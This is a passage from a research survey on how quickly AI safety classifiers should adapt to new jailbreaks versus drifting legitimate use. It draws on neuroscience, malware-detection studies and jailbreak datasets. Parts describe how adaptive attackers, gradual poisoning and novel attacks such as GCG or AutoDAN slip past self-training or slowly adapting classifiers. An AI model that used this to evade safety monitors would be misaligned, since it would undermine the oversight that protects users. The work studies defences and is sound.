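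Having two networks seems to help, since a version with one network doing both jobs did significantly worse. Training the slow network on labels instead of unlabelled images made less difference, reducing the score on the first test from 73.2% to 71.0%, still above the best rival. Neither comparison tests two learning rates. A rival called CLSER comes closer to the idea of learning at two speeds, because it updates one learner more often than the other.

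A more recent system freezes the slow network altogether. In *Episodic looking*, Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) trained a fast network to change how a frozen one interprets an image. The fast network gets eight looks at each image and is rewarded whenever its adjustments bring the frozen network closer to the right answer. They tested the system on a series of two-way choices, such as fish or aquatic mammal, and introduced new species one at a time.

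The combined system lost at most 4.6 percentage points on average on what it had learned earlier, compared with 16 points when the slow network was simply retrained. But it learned each new species less well (78.9% against 90.0%), so the two had about the same overall accuracy. A much simpler method, which keeps a running average of the frozen network's features for each class and picks the nearest, did better than both. It reached 80.8% and lost only 2.3 points. This method is close to the prototype classifier, which also uses running averages, and its results suggest that much of the protection against forgetting comes from good frozen features.

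Frozen features also limit how well the system can separate similar classes. Most of the forgetting in the test with fish and aquatic mammals came from confusing sharks with dolphins and whales, which the frozen network represents in very similar ways. Likewise, if a frozen safety classifier represents an attack and a legitimate request almost identically, adding a store of recent cases on top of it won't reliably separate them. Rawlinson and Kowadlo plan to replay the fast network's memories to the slow one, which is the half of CLS that their system leaves out.

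### One bad meal

Some natural learning does treat danger differently. McClelland and colleagues describe an animal's ability to connect the taste of a food with later sickness as a second form of fast learning, quite different from the hippocampal one. They argue that it would make sense for evolution to provide such a system where survival depends on adapting very quickly.

In classic experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, John Garcia and colleagues showed that rats avoid a new flavour if they fall ill after drinking it. Later work showed that a single experience is often enough, even if the illness starts hours after the drink. In most other kinds of conditioning, a delay that long would prevent learning.

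The learning is also selective. In one experiment, rats drank flavoured water while a light flashed and a device clicked. Rats that were then made ill avoided the flavour afterwards, while rats that were given a shock avoided water that came with the light and noise. Rats can learn from one case because they start with a strong assumption about which causes go with which harms. A classifier that sees one new jailbreak, such as a story containing coded text, has no such assumption, so it can't tell whether the story, the coded text or the combination mattered.

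Taste learning doesn't support the idea that normality has to be learned slowly. Rats drink little of an unfamiliar liquid at first, but they drink more within a few exposures if nothing bad happens. Even a short history of drinking a flavour safely makes it harder to condition an aversion to it. An operator could similarly require more confirmed attacks before blocking a kind of request with a long harmless history, although an attacker could try to build up such a history deliberately.

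The system makes mistakes even with this protection. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein reported that children who ate an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that causes nausea tended to refuse that flavour later, even though the ice cream hadn't made them sick. Researchers also disagree about how special taste aversion is. Alexandra Logue argued in 1979 that it follows the same general laws as other conditioning and differs mainly in degree. If so, its speed is weaker evidence about whether brains need a separate system for danger.

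### Fear that fades but comes back

Fear conditioning gives a second example of danger learning outside the hippocampus. Kim and Fanselow's rats had heard a tone with each shock. Destroying the hippocampus soon afterwards wiped out their fear of the chamber but left their fear of the tone intact. Simple links between one cue and a threat depend heavily on the amygdala, a separate brain structure.

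Frightening memories may also last longer. McClelland and colleagues compared these rats with others that had learned which food another rat had been eating. In their model, the hippocampal trace of the food decayed five times as fast as that of the shock. They suggest the shock mattered more to the animal. But the shocked rats had 15 pairings of tone and shock, and another researcher found that fewer pairings made the memory of the place less persistent, so repetition could explain part of the difference.

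The asymmetry is clearest when the danger ends. If a rat has learned to fear a tone that came with a shock, and the tone then sounds repeatedly without the shock, the rat gradually stops reacting. Psychologists call this extinction. Yet the fear can return after a few weeks, after a single unexpected shock, or when the rat hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened. The psychologist Mark Bouton and others therefore argue that extinction leaves the original memory intact and adds a new one, roughly that the tone is safe in that place.

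Fear learning and extinction are the closest natural match to a classifier that is quick to start blocking and slow to start permitting, but speed is only part of the difference. Extinction can take a single session, and the more lasting difference is that fear carries over to new places more easily than safety does. It is also not settled whether the old fear memory always survives extinction. Some experiments from 2009 onwards suggested that briefly reviving a fear before extinction could weaken the original memory, but attempts to repeat them have had mixed results.

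The arrangement makes sense for an animal because ignoring a predator can kill it, whereas fleeing from nothing only loses it a meal. But fear can spread too far. In a study by Shmuel Lissek and colleagues (2010), volunteers learned that a ring of a certain size predicted a shock. Those with panic disorder then reacted to a wider range of ring sizes than healthy volunteers did. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that post-traumatic stress disorder may involve runaway replay, in which one terrible experience is reactivated so often that it dominates. The penguin network failed in a similar way when it was trained repeatedly on one exception and applied it to almost everything. An operator who retrains a classifier on a single alarming incident risks the same result.

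### Immune systems and sudden change

Immune systems can fail in the opposite direction, by tolerating something harmful because it arrived slowly. In 2013, Thomas Pradeu, Sébastien Jaeger and Eric Vivier proposed the discontinuity theory of immunity, which holds that immune cells respond to sudden changes in the molecules they encounter and come to tolerate whatever changes slowly or is always present. The usual account, that the body attacks what is foreign and spares what is its own, has trouble explaining some cases, such as the trillions of foreign bacteria that live in a healthy gut.

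Several observations fit this. Natural killer cells, which destroy infected and cancerous cells, become less responsive under constant stimulation. T cells, another type of immune cell, often lose much of their function during long infections. Allergists use a similar effect when they give a patient small, gradually increasing doses of an allergen over many months, which can reduce the allergic reaction.

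The evidence for speed itself is weaker, because speed usually comes with other differences. A fast infection tends to damage more tissue than a slow one, and the damage also provokes an immune response. Slow tumours often actively suppress immune cells, so their survival doesn't show that slowness protected them. Autoimmune diseases are also hard for the theory to explain, since they involve prolonged attacks on molecules that have been in the body all along. Defenders of the theory can reply that something must have changed suddenly to start the attack, but this is hard to test unless they specify in advance how fast a change has to be for each type of cell.

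Even if the theory is right, it describes a detector with an adjustable baseline, much like anomaly detection, and explains little about how the immune system learns particular threats. It learns those through memory cells, which form after an infection or vaccination and can last for years. This learning isn't especially fast, because the first response tailored to a new microbe takes days to build up. Only later responses to the same microbe are quicker.

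The running average shows why such a detector misses slow threats. Suppose it raises an alarm when a new observation exceeds its baseline by more than θ. If the observations rise by a steady amount s each time, the baseline follows them and the gap settles at s/η. The detector therefore raises an alarm only if

s > ηθ

With θ = 1, a steady rise triggers no alarm if it is below 0.2 per observation for a baseline with η = 0.2, or below 0.01 for one with η = 0.01. A sudden jump of 2 triggers an alarm with either baseline. The slower baseline detects threats that grow 20 times more slowly, but it also raises more alarms about harmless trends. As long as η is above zero, a threat can grow slowly enough to go undetected. A tumour may grow that slowly by chance, whereas someone attempting gradual poisoning can choose the pace.

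## How fast do threats and legitimate use change?

An adapting baseline helps an attacker who can choose the pace, so an operator needs a good reason to let it adapt at all. The reason is drift, meaning change over time in attacks, legitimate use, or what ought to count as acceptable. The case for a slow baseline depends on legitimate use drifting more slowly than attacks. If it drifts just as fast, a slow baseline will block more and more harmless requests.

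### The best learning rate for a moving target

Take the running average again, in which the baseline m becomes (1 − η)m + ηx. Suppose that the true value it estimates moves by a random amount at each step, with mean zero and variance q. Each observation x equals the current true value plus independent noise with variance r. Let P be the baseline's average squared error. When the true value moves, the error grows from P to P + q. The update then shrinks the old error by a factor of 1 − η and adds η times the new noise, which gives

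(1 − η)²(P + q) + η²r

In the long run this has to equal P again. Solving for P, and assuming that η is small, gives

P ≈ ηr/2 + q/(2η)

The first term is noise that gets into the baseline, and it grows with η. The second comes from lagging behind the true value, and it shrinks as η grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(q/r), where it equals √(qr). Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, derive the same two terms for a broad class of learning methods. Their results for gradient descent assume a single best solution, which deep networks don't have.

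In the example below, threats and legitimate use have the same noise (r = 1), but threats have 400 times the drift variance.

| Learning rate | Error on threats (q = 0.04) | Error on legitimate use (q = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: 0.2 for threats, 0.01 for legitimate use | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Shared: 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.026 |
| Shared: 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The shared rate of 0.14 gives the lowest combined error. It is almost as good for threats as their own best rate, but it makes the error on legitimate use seven times as large. So in this example, legitimate users get most of the benefit of a second learning rate.

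Separate rates help only if the ratio of drift to noise differs between threats and legitimate use. If threat observations were also 400 times as noisy (r = 400), the best rate for threats would be 0.01 as well. Confirming each attack first, as Sangfor's staff do, reduces this noise and so raises the best rate for threats, even if they drift no faster than legitimate use.

The amount of data also matters, because q is the drift per observation. Suppose attacks and legitimate use drift equally fast per day, but the operator sees 10,000 legitimate requests for every confirmed attack. The drift between consecutive legitimate requests is then 10,000 times smaller than between consecutive confirmed attacks, so the best η is 100 times lower and the window covers 100 times as many observations. But the requests arrive 10,000 times as often, so the window is 100 times shorter in days. If the data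 isn't poisoned, this operator should update the baseline faster, measured in days, than the threat knowledge. The two windows would cover the same number of days only if legitimate use moved a hundredth as far as attacks in a typical day. The operator might still prefer a longer baseline window to protect against gradual poisoning, but that reason is separate from drift.

### Drift that keeps going in one direction

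The baseline falls further behind a steady trend than behind random steps of the same size, because random steps partly cancel out. It trails a steady movement of δ per step by about δ/η, as it does with the slow threats that escape an adjustable detector. With δ = 0.01, the lag is 0.05 at η = 0.2 and 1 at η = 0.01. These steps have the same mean square (0.0001) as those of legitimate use in the table, but the squared error at η = 0.01 is about 1 instead of 0.01. The best rate rises to about 0.07. Vlaski and colleagues likewise find that the penalty for a steady trend grows with 1/η², compared with 1/η for random movement.

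This could easily happen to a safety classifier. Users might give an AI system slightly longer and more complicated tasks each week. If the operator slowed the baseline's updates because each weekly change was tiny, the baseline would fall well behind actual use.

*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) gives a bound that covers both cases. It assumes only a limit on the sum of the squared movements, whatever their direction. The learning rate that minimises the bound grows with the cube root of the drift-to-noise ratio, rather than the square root as in the random model. The 400-fold difference in the table would then justify rates that differ by a factor of about 7 instead of 20. Under certain conditions, no other method can improve on the resulting worst-case error by more than a constant factor, even if it uses future observations.

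Khodadadian also shows that correlated errors call for a lower rate. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the noise counts three times as much as it would with independent errors. A classifier therefore learns much less from a thousand copies of one popular prompt than from a thousand independent prompts.

An operator rarely knows q or r. Khodadadian suggests running several estimates at different rates and giving more weight to those that do best on extra, unbiased observations of the target. For a safety classifier, those observations could come from a random sample of traffic that people have labelled.

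### Ten months of jailbreaks

JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset that Piet and colleagues published in April 2025, is the most direct measurement of drift in attacks on AI systems. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates posted on the website JailbreakChat. Each template works with many harmful requests, and the researchers paired it with a new one each time. They had no record of how often people used each template, so they relied on archived counts of users' votes. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks, favouring either the templates with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, with an equal chance of each. The other 900 came from online forums, and the researchers checked and relabelled them before use. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations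 with a publicly available chatbot, but the pace of change in the attacks depends partly on a guess about how people choose jailbreaks.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter classifier on human-labeled data from the first month and did not update it afterward. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

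They then tried self-training. Each week, the current classifier labelled all the new prompts, and they trained the next version on everything collected so far as if those labels were correct. Detection rose to 99.7% at the same false positive rate, as high as with weekly human labels. This works when new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for last week's classifier to recognise them. The next version can then learn their new features from those labels and recognise slightly more distant variants.

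It worked less well with a smaller model or fewer human labels at the start. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Classifier and initial human labels | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, one month | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, one week | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| TinyLlama (about a third of the size), one month | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |
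| 3 billion parameters, frozen except for a final layer, one month | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

With only one week of human labels, self-training did slightly worse than doing nothing, and the classifier could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months, the same as the classifier that was never retrained. Human labels kept detection at 99.6% or higher on all three schedules.

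For these attacks, a good starting sample mattered more than frequent retraining. After starting with a full month of human labels, the classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of the data, whether it was retrained on its own labels monthly or weekly.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, also warn that letting a detector of malicious software label its own training data can reinforce its existing errors. They have experts label a few informative files first, retrain the detector, and only then let it label files that it is confident about. This cut the labelling work by up to 90% with about the same accuracy as labelling everything. One version sets separate confidence thresholds for malicious and legitimate files to stop the far more common legitimate files from dominating the training data. In effect,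 this also lets an operator choose how readily the detector learns about each type.

### Attacks unlike the old ones

Self-training fails when an attack has little in common with earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested this with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that generate text to attach to a harmful request. Neither appears in their dataset. Among attacks that got a harmful answer from the LLM, the self-trained classifier caught only 14% of those made with GCG and 10% of those made with AutoDAN. Retraining the classifier on its own labels would not have helped much, because those labels would have marked most of these attacks as harmless.

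The team's second system, called active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It checks how prompts affect an LLM, starting with those that have already produced a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, and the system then replaces that request with ten other harmful ones. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a general-purpose jailbreak.

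Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the ordinary jailbreaks in the dataset that produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%, and its performance did not decline over the ten months. It caught only 81.5% of all attempts because it ignores those that fail. It also acts only after an LLM has answered, and it needs ten more answers for each suspicious prompt. The researchers suggest using it to find new attacks, which analysts could examine and then add to the classifier's training data.

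The drift variance q describes the gradual turnover among the 76 templates fairly well, but it poorly describes the arrival of a new method like GCG. A high learning rate doesn't help with a new method until someone has correctly labelled a few examples. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that new methods keep appearing after deployment, and proposes an alarm for attacks that no known method explains.

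### Adaptive attackers and changing labels

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the classifier or don't adapt to it. *TIF* (2025), a study of Android malware, similarly covers natural drift, in which malware changes as new families emerge and old ones are modified, and leaves out attackers who use knowledge of the detector to evade it. In JailbreaksOverTime, natural drift was slow enough for self-training to work. But an attacker who knew that the classifier trained on its own labels could look for prompts that it wrongly accepts and send many of them, so this success is little evidence that self-training is safe against gradual poisoning.

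The dataset also leaves out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single request. Both may drift differently from the general-purpose templates that people share online.

Another assumption is that the right label for a given prompt never changes. Many researchers reserve the term concept drift for changes in the right label for the same input. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) gives the example of a new malware family that looks the same as legitimate apps in every feature available to the classifier, so those features then need a different label. A change in the developer's policy has the same effect on a safety classifier, because requests that were acceptable last month may now count as harmful, or the reverse.

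*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that a change in what counts as a threat is hard to detect, because the traffic itself may look the same as before. When it does, a baseline that learns from unlabelled traffic misses the change however fast it learns, so someone has to decide on the new labels and retrain the classifier.

JailbreaksOverTime contains real benign prompts from the whole period, so it could show how fast legitimate use drifts. It plots the highest score that any benign prompt received each day, averaged over 28 days, but it discusses only the drift in jailbreaks and doesn't quantify the drift in benign prompts. Its main comparisons also hold the false positive rate constant. If benign scores rose, the threshold would have to rise too, and the classifier would miss more jailbreaks. Some of the fixed classifier's decline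 could therefore come from benign drift.

### How much ordinary behaviour drifts

Malware researchers have better evidence on this question because they have studied the decline of detectors for longer. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on a year of Android apps and saw its F1 score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They attribute the drop to changes in both malicious and benign apps. According to *DRMD* (2025), legitimate apps change because developers keep adding features, while malware changes because malware developers imitate legitimate apps to avoid detection.

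Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, separated the effect of changes in malware from the effect of changes in legitimate apps, using Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They started with a classifier trained on the first six months. For each later month, they trained one new version with that month's malware added and another with both that month's malware and its legitimate apps added. They tested both on other apps from the same month. The two versions had about the same F1 score, so adding recent legitimate apps made almost no difference. F1 falls when false alarms increase, so outdated training data on legitimate apps should have lowered the score of the version updated only with malware.

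Most of the decline came from two of the five malware families studied. One, Dnotua, was absent from the first six months and became common only in the third year. The other, Airpush, was there from the start but changed. A classifier trained only on early Airpush samples and legitimate apps caught 51% of later Airpush samples, while one trained the same way for a family called Revmob caught 100% of later Revmob samples. Because families differ this much, no single learning rate suits all threats.

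The study is good evidence for slow drift in legitimate use, but it covers only one kind of software and one simple classifier. Some other malware studies assume that legitimate software is stable. *LFreeDA* (2025), for example, tests detectors on malware sorted by month, but its legitimate Windows files have no dates, so its results cannot show any drift in them.

Another test on Windows files found changes in both malware and legitimate files. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a detector was trained on three months of files and tested on each later month. Its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of legitimate files, but it flagged 0.35% and 0.62% in two of the months. Malware doesn't affect the false positive rate and the threshold was fixed, so the most likely cause is a change in the legitimate files, although a threshold chosen on the training period can also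 flag too many files from the start. With monthly retraining, the rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19%, except for one month at 0.34%.

Malware changed more over the same period. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of each month's malware, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of them, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a detector ranks malicious files above legitimate ones, never fell below 0.9986, so it revealed neither problem. The paper recommends tracking how often files cross the alert threshold.

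Over longer periods, normal behaviour can change enough to make an old baseline misleading. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, studied ten years of network traffic at Kyoto University. The further apart two years were, the less alike their normal traffic generally looked. They trained anomaly detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on later years. On traffic from 2014 and 2015, the detectors did worse than chance, meaning they tended to rate attacks as more normal than normal traffic. Attacks from those two years looked quite similar to normal traffic from the training years.

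These figures probably exaggerate the drift in ordinary use. The traffic came from honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers, and nearly 90% of it was malicious. The small remainder counted as normal, and it may not resemble the traffic of real users. Still, the study gives plausible causes of drift that would apply elsewhere, such as software updates, changes in users' interests, and people joining and leaving the network.

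Ordinary behaviour can also change almost overnight. When France went into lockdown in spring 2020, models that forecast electricity use from past data missed the sudden change and performed badly. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, reduced the errors significantly with fine-tuning and Kalman filters. They also used data from Italy's lockdown to anticipate the change in France. In the simple model above, a Kalman filter is a running average that sets its own learning rate from estimates of q and r.

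A slow baseline works badly here. If it halves the weight of old data every 30 days, then after a two-month lockdown it still gives a quarter of its weight to data from before the lockdown, just as behaviour changes again. Behaviour may also not return to its old pattern. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that electricity use in a Melbourne building complex, and the number of pedestrians in the city, did not fully return to their earlier patterns after the first lockdown. Freezing the old baseline until the lockdown ended would therefore have left it wrong afterwards too.

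Security systems that use facial recognition also had to adapt when people began wearing masks, an example that *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) uses to illustrate concept drift. Masked faces had been unusual and perhaps suspicious, but they became normal within weeks. An AI company could cause a similarly sudden change by releasing a product that people use in a new way. It would at least know the release date in advance, and could collect and check examples of the new use before changing the baseline, much as the French forecasters learned from Italy.

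Tests of drift in safety classifiers don't necessarily measure how fast threats or legitimate use change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) evaluates drift alarms by switching from benign prompts to sets that are mostly harmful, which shows whether an alarm notices a large change but not how fast legitimate use changes. An operator could find out by repeating Chow and colleagues' comparison on its own traffic. It would update one classifier with this month's attacks alone and another with this month's attacks and legitimate requests, then compare their false positives on requests that neither had seen. The difference would show how many more legitimate requests are wrongly flagged when the baseline is outdated.

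## How quickly can a safety classifier learn a new threat?

An operator first needs correctly labelled examples to fix a classifier that misses a new kind of attack. Defences meant to withstand every jailbreak kept failing, some within hours of release, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* to watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing only a few examples. They tested how few would be enough.

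### Turning one example into a thousand

The researchers collected successful attacks made with six published strategies and gave the defence a few examples of each strategy. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, each using the same strategy for a different harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, on all of these. They added an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, which JailbreaksOverTime also used.

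With one example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, or more than 240-fold. Real attackers modify what a defender has blocked, so the team also tested an unseen variant of each strategy. The success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%, or more than 15-fold.

A classifier could get such results by blocking more of everything. To prevent this, the team adjusted the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks, until the system refused the same share of harmless queries as before the update. They did this on the training data, and refusals of other WildChat queries still rose slightly. Peng and colleagues point out that the comparison still favours the updated classifier, because it had trained on WildChat prompts and the original probably hadn't. The refusal rate can also stay the same while the refused queries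 change, for example if a classifier stops refusing some medical questions and starts refusing an equal number of short stories.

The imitations made a large difference, although many were poor copies. When the team repeated the one real example instead, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original strategies and the variants. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. A defender with enough computing power can therefore learn a strategy without waiting for many real attacks.

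But the experiment measured speed by the number of examples needed, starting only after the defender had noticed a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later check of the LLM's answers would reveal the attack. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause serious damage, because the damage comes before the classifier is updated. Anthropic lists rapid response as one of several safeguards, alongside real-time classifiers and a bug bounty programme that rewards outsiders for reporting jailbreaks.

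### Where to put the new knowledge

Fine-tuning is one way to teach a classifier to detect a new threat. The main alternatives differ in how much work each new threat takes, how well they handle variants, and how easily an operator can undo a mistake.

| Method | Work for each new threat | Unseen variants | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that match text | Write and test a pattern | Weak | Delete the rule |
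| Stored examples | Add cases to a store | Better than rules | Delete the cases |
| Small add-on weights | A short training run | Good | Remove the add-on |
| Full retraining | Hours of training, then tests | Good | Restore the previous version |
| A written policy | Edit the text | Depends on the model that reads it | Restore the old text |

Peng and colleagues tested the first three. For the rules, a language model wrote text patterns and revised any that matched known harmless prompts. After one example, the rules cut attacks that used the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on the variants. NIST's signature for "freepics.exe" has the same weakness.

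The stored-example method gave the classifier each new request together with the five most similar known attacks. Its performance fell less on the variants than the rules' performance did. Ming and colleagues say that stored examples generalise weakly to variants, but they didn't test a stored-example method. Peng and colleagues stored only attacks, a design that Choi and colleagues later found causes unnecessary refusals.

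Stores also need maintenance when the underlying model changes, because they find similar cases by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that small model updates can silently break toxicity detectors built on embeddings, and it recommends retraining these detectors after every update.

For fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

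W becomes W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B can be 4,096 × 8 and A can be 8 × 4,096. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Removing BA restores the old classifier exactly. But while BA is in place, it can change the verdict on any request, including ones unrelated to the new threat, so freezing W doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and correct its output. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) add a wrapper that reads the classifier's internal representations, estimates how likely each verdict is to conflict with the operator's policy, and reverses the likely mistakes. At best, the wrapper caught 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed. It also repaired most episodes of drift in their deployment study, and they reserved fine-tuning for the rest.

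Companies mix these methods. When the UK AI Security Institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities to OpenAI, the company responded to some by changing the product, to others by fixing how it enforced its policies, and to others with focused training of its classifiers.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier infers its policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that take the written policy as input along with the content and reason about whether the content violates it. A developer can change what these models block by editing the policy.

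OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, whose policies it can update faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner should examine.

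A classifier that can be updated quickly isn't necessarily accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model applied several policies at once and had to get every label right. The larger public model did so for 46.3% of items and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. This scoring is strict, since with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was 93% accurate on each policy would get every label right for only 48% of items. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the policy-reading models.

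Editing the policy may also fail to change the verdicts. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that a model can keep relying on category names it memorised in training, so SingGuard is trained on the same content under different policies, with the correct label worked out for each. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found the reverse problem. Some verdicts flipped when policies were reworded, even though annotators had certified that the meaning was the same. The model that was least sensitive to rewording under one policy was the most sensitive under another. An operator would therefore need to test an edited policy much as it would test a retrained classifier.

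Later systems are faster. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a test with rules that its model had not seen in training. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 71.8% accuracy on that test and 89.3% on another, using a 4-billion-parameter model. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses the reasoning into ten internal steps instead of written sentences. Its classifier ran about 11 times faster than a reasoning model of similar size and averaged 84.5% accuracy. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which arranges its policies in an editable tree, reports 93.7% accuracy with an average delay of 58 milliseconds. Its permission gate also reviewed an AI agent's actions faster than an LLM did, but the agent completed fewer of its normal tasks. Each system used its own set of tests, so their accuracies can't be used to rank them.

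Classifiers that read a written policy probably handle new categories of harm better than new ways of disguising a harmful request. An operator that decides to prohibit help with gambling can write the rule the same day. If a request hides its purpose so well that the model doesn't recognise it, a clearer rule against that purpose won't help. Ming and colleagues similarly object that an attack in an unfamiliar form may not match updated rules and prompts.

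An edit can take effect quickly, but some developers deliberately slow it down. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), each AI agent has lists of allowed and blocked intents. A new version first runs in shadow mode, judging a sample of live traffic without affecting users, and analysts examine where it disagrees with the active version. If it fails the tests, the old version stays active. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), a system for protecting AI agents, puts the label "Change rarely" on the file that governs how to interpret its classifier's verdicts. It also forbids updates based on a single false positive or false negative.

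### Learning only from what looks unusual

All these methods depend on someone or something noticing the threat. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step, working with Transurban, a toll-road company developing an LLM assistant for its customers. In their first test, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts after one type of jailbreak disguised them.

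AdaptiveGuard combines a 137-million-parameter classifier with a detector for unusual inputs. The detector measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt, adjusting for how much ordinary prompts vary. The system updates itself with LoRA only when the smaller of these two distances exceeds a threshold, set at the 99th percentile of distances in the training data.

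The detector found 95.5% of the prompts from ten types of jailbreak. The developers then updated the classifier on one detected jailbreak at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, at 0.6 seconds each, although the hardest type took 38. In a separate run, a single copy of the classifier learned all ten types in sequence and caught every test attack. But the developers tested it on each type just after that type's updates, so the result doesn't show whether it could still detect earlier types after learning later ones.

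The updates used only harmful prompts, so the classifier could have improved by blocking more of everything. Yang and colleagues checked for forgetting on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts in ordinary language. After the LoRA updates, the classifier had an F1 of 85%. With full fine-tuning it had an F1 of 80%, which looks like a modest loss. However, a classifier that blocked all 954 prompts would score

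2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3%

if unsafe prompts count as the positive class. It would also catch every jailbreak. The fully fine-tuned version matched this almost exactly, so it may have learned to block nearly everything. The LoRA version did better, but an F1 of 85% could mean that it blocked none of the safe prompts or more than 200 of them. A separate false positive rate would have settled the matter.

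False alarms from the detector could be a bigger problem in live use than in the test. Its reported precision implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. These false alarms had little effect on the test results because the test contained slightly more jailbreaks than ordinary prompts. If only one live request in a thousand were an attack, and the detector flagged ordinary requests at the same rate, it would flag more than 30 of them for each attack. If a system then learned to treat every flagged request as harmful, most of those training examples would be mislabeled.

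Sangfor's tests showed the opposite failure, in which the detector never reacts. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past the company's own classifier. It did well on the three new jailbreak techniques. But on one new category of harm, false claims about which country a territory belongs to, its F1 was only 18.80 out of 100, lower than the 21.56 Sangfor's classifier scored before any training on that category. The false claims appeared in ordinary sentences, so AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual and never updated.

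### From a missed threat to a new version

Ming and colleagues built SESG to learn both new techniques and new categories. The pipeline now updates Sangfor's classifier. Staff collect new techniques from clients, internal testing, research papers and security forums. They hear about most new categories from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through.

SESG also looks for categories that nobody has reported. It embeds each conversation and measures its average distance in meaning from the ten nearest training examples. It then clusters the most distant conversations and sends any cluster of at least 30 conversations to the staff, who decide whether it is a new harm, harmless drift or noise. All three can be equally far from the training data, so an operator can't tell from the distance alone whether to update the threat knowledge or the baseline.

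Once staff have confirmed a threat, an update goes through these steps:

1. **Evidence (about 2 hours).** Staff prepare at least 30 examples and a description that includes what doesn't count. For gambling, the description covers advice on how to bet and excludes discussion aimed at regulation or prevention.
2. **Generation (about 5 hours).** Language models write about 4,000 samples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they apply the same style of rewriting to harmful and harmless requests, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the style itself. For a new category, every harmless sample is about the same topic as the harmful ones.
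3. **Checking and rebalancing (about 3 hours).** A model checks each label against the staff's description. The deployed classifier then judges each sample eight times, and a sample counts as hard if the classifier ever gets it wrong or has an average confidence of 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard samples and some of the easy ones.
4. **Retraining (about 6 hours).** SESG trains a new classifier from the base model on the selected samples and those kept from earlier rounds. If the result is bad, Sangfor can discard it and nothing carries over into the next round.
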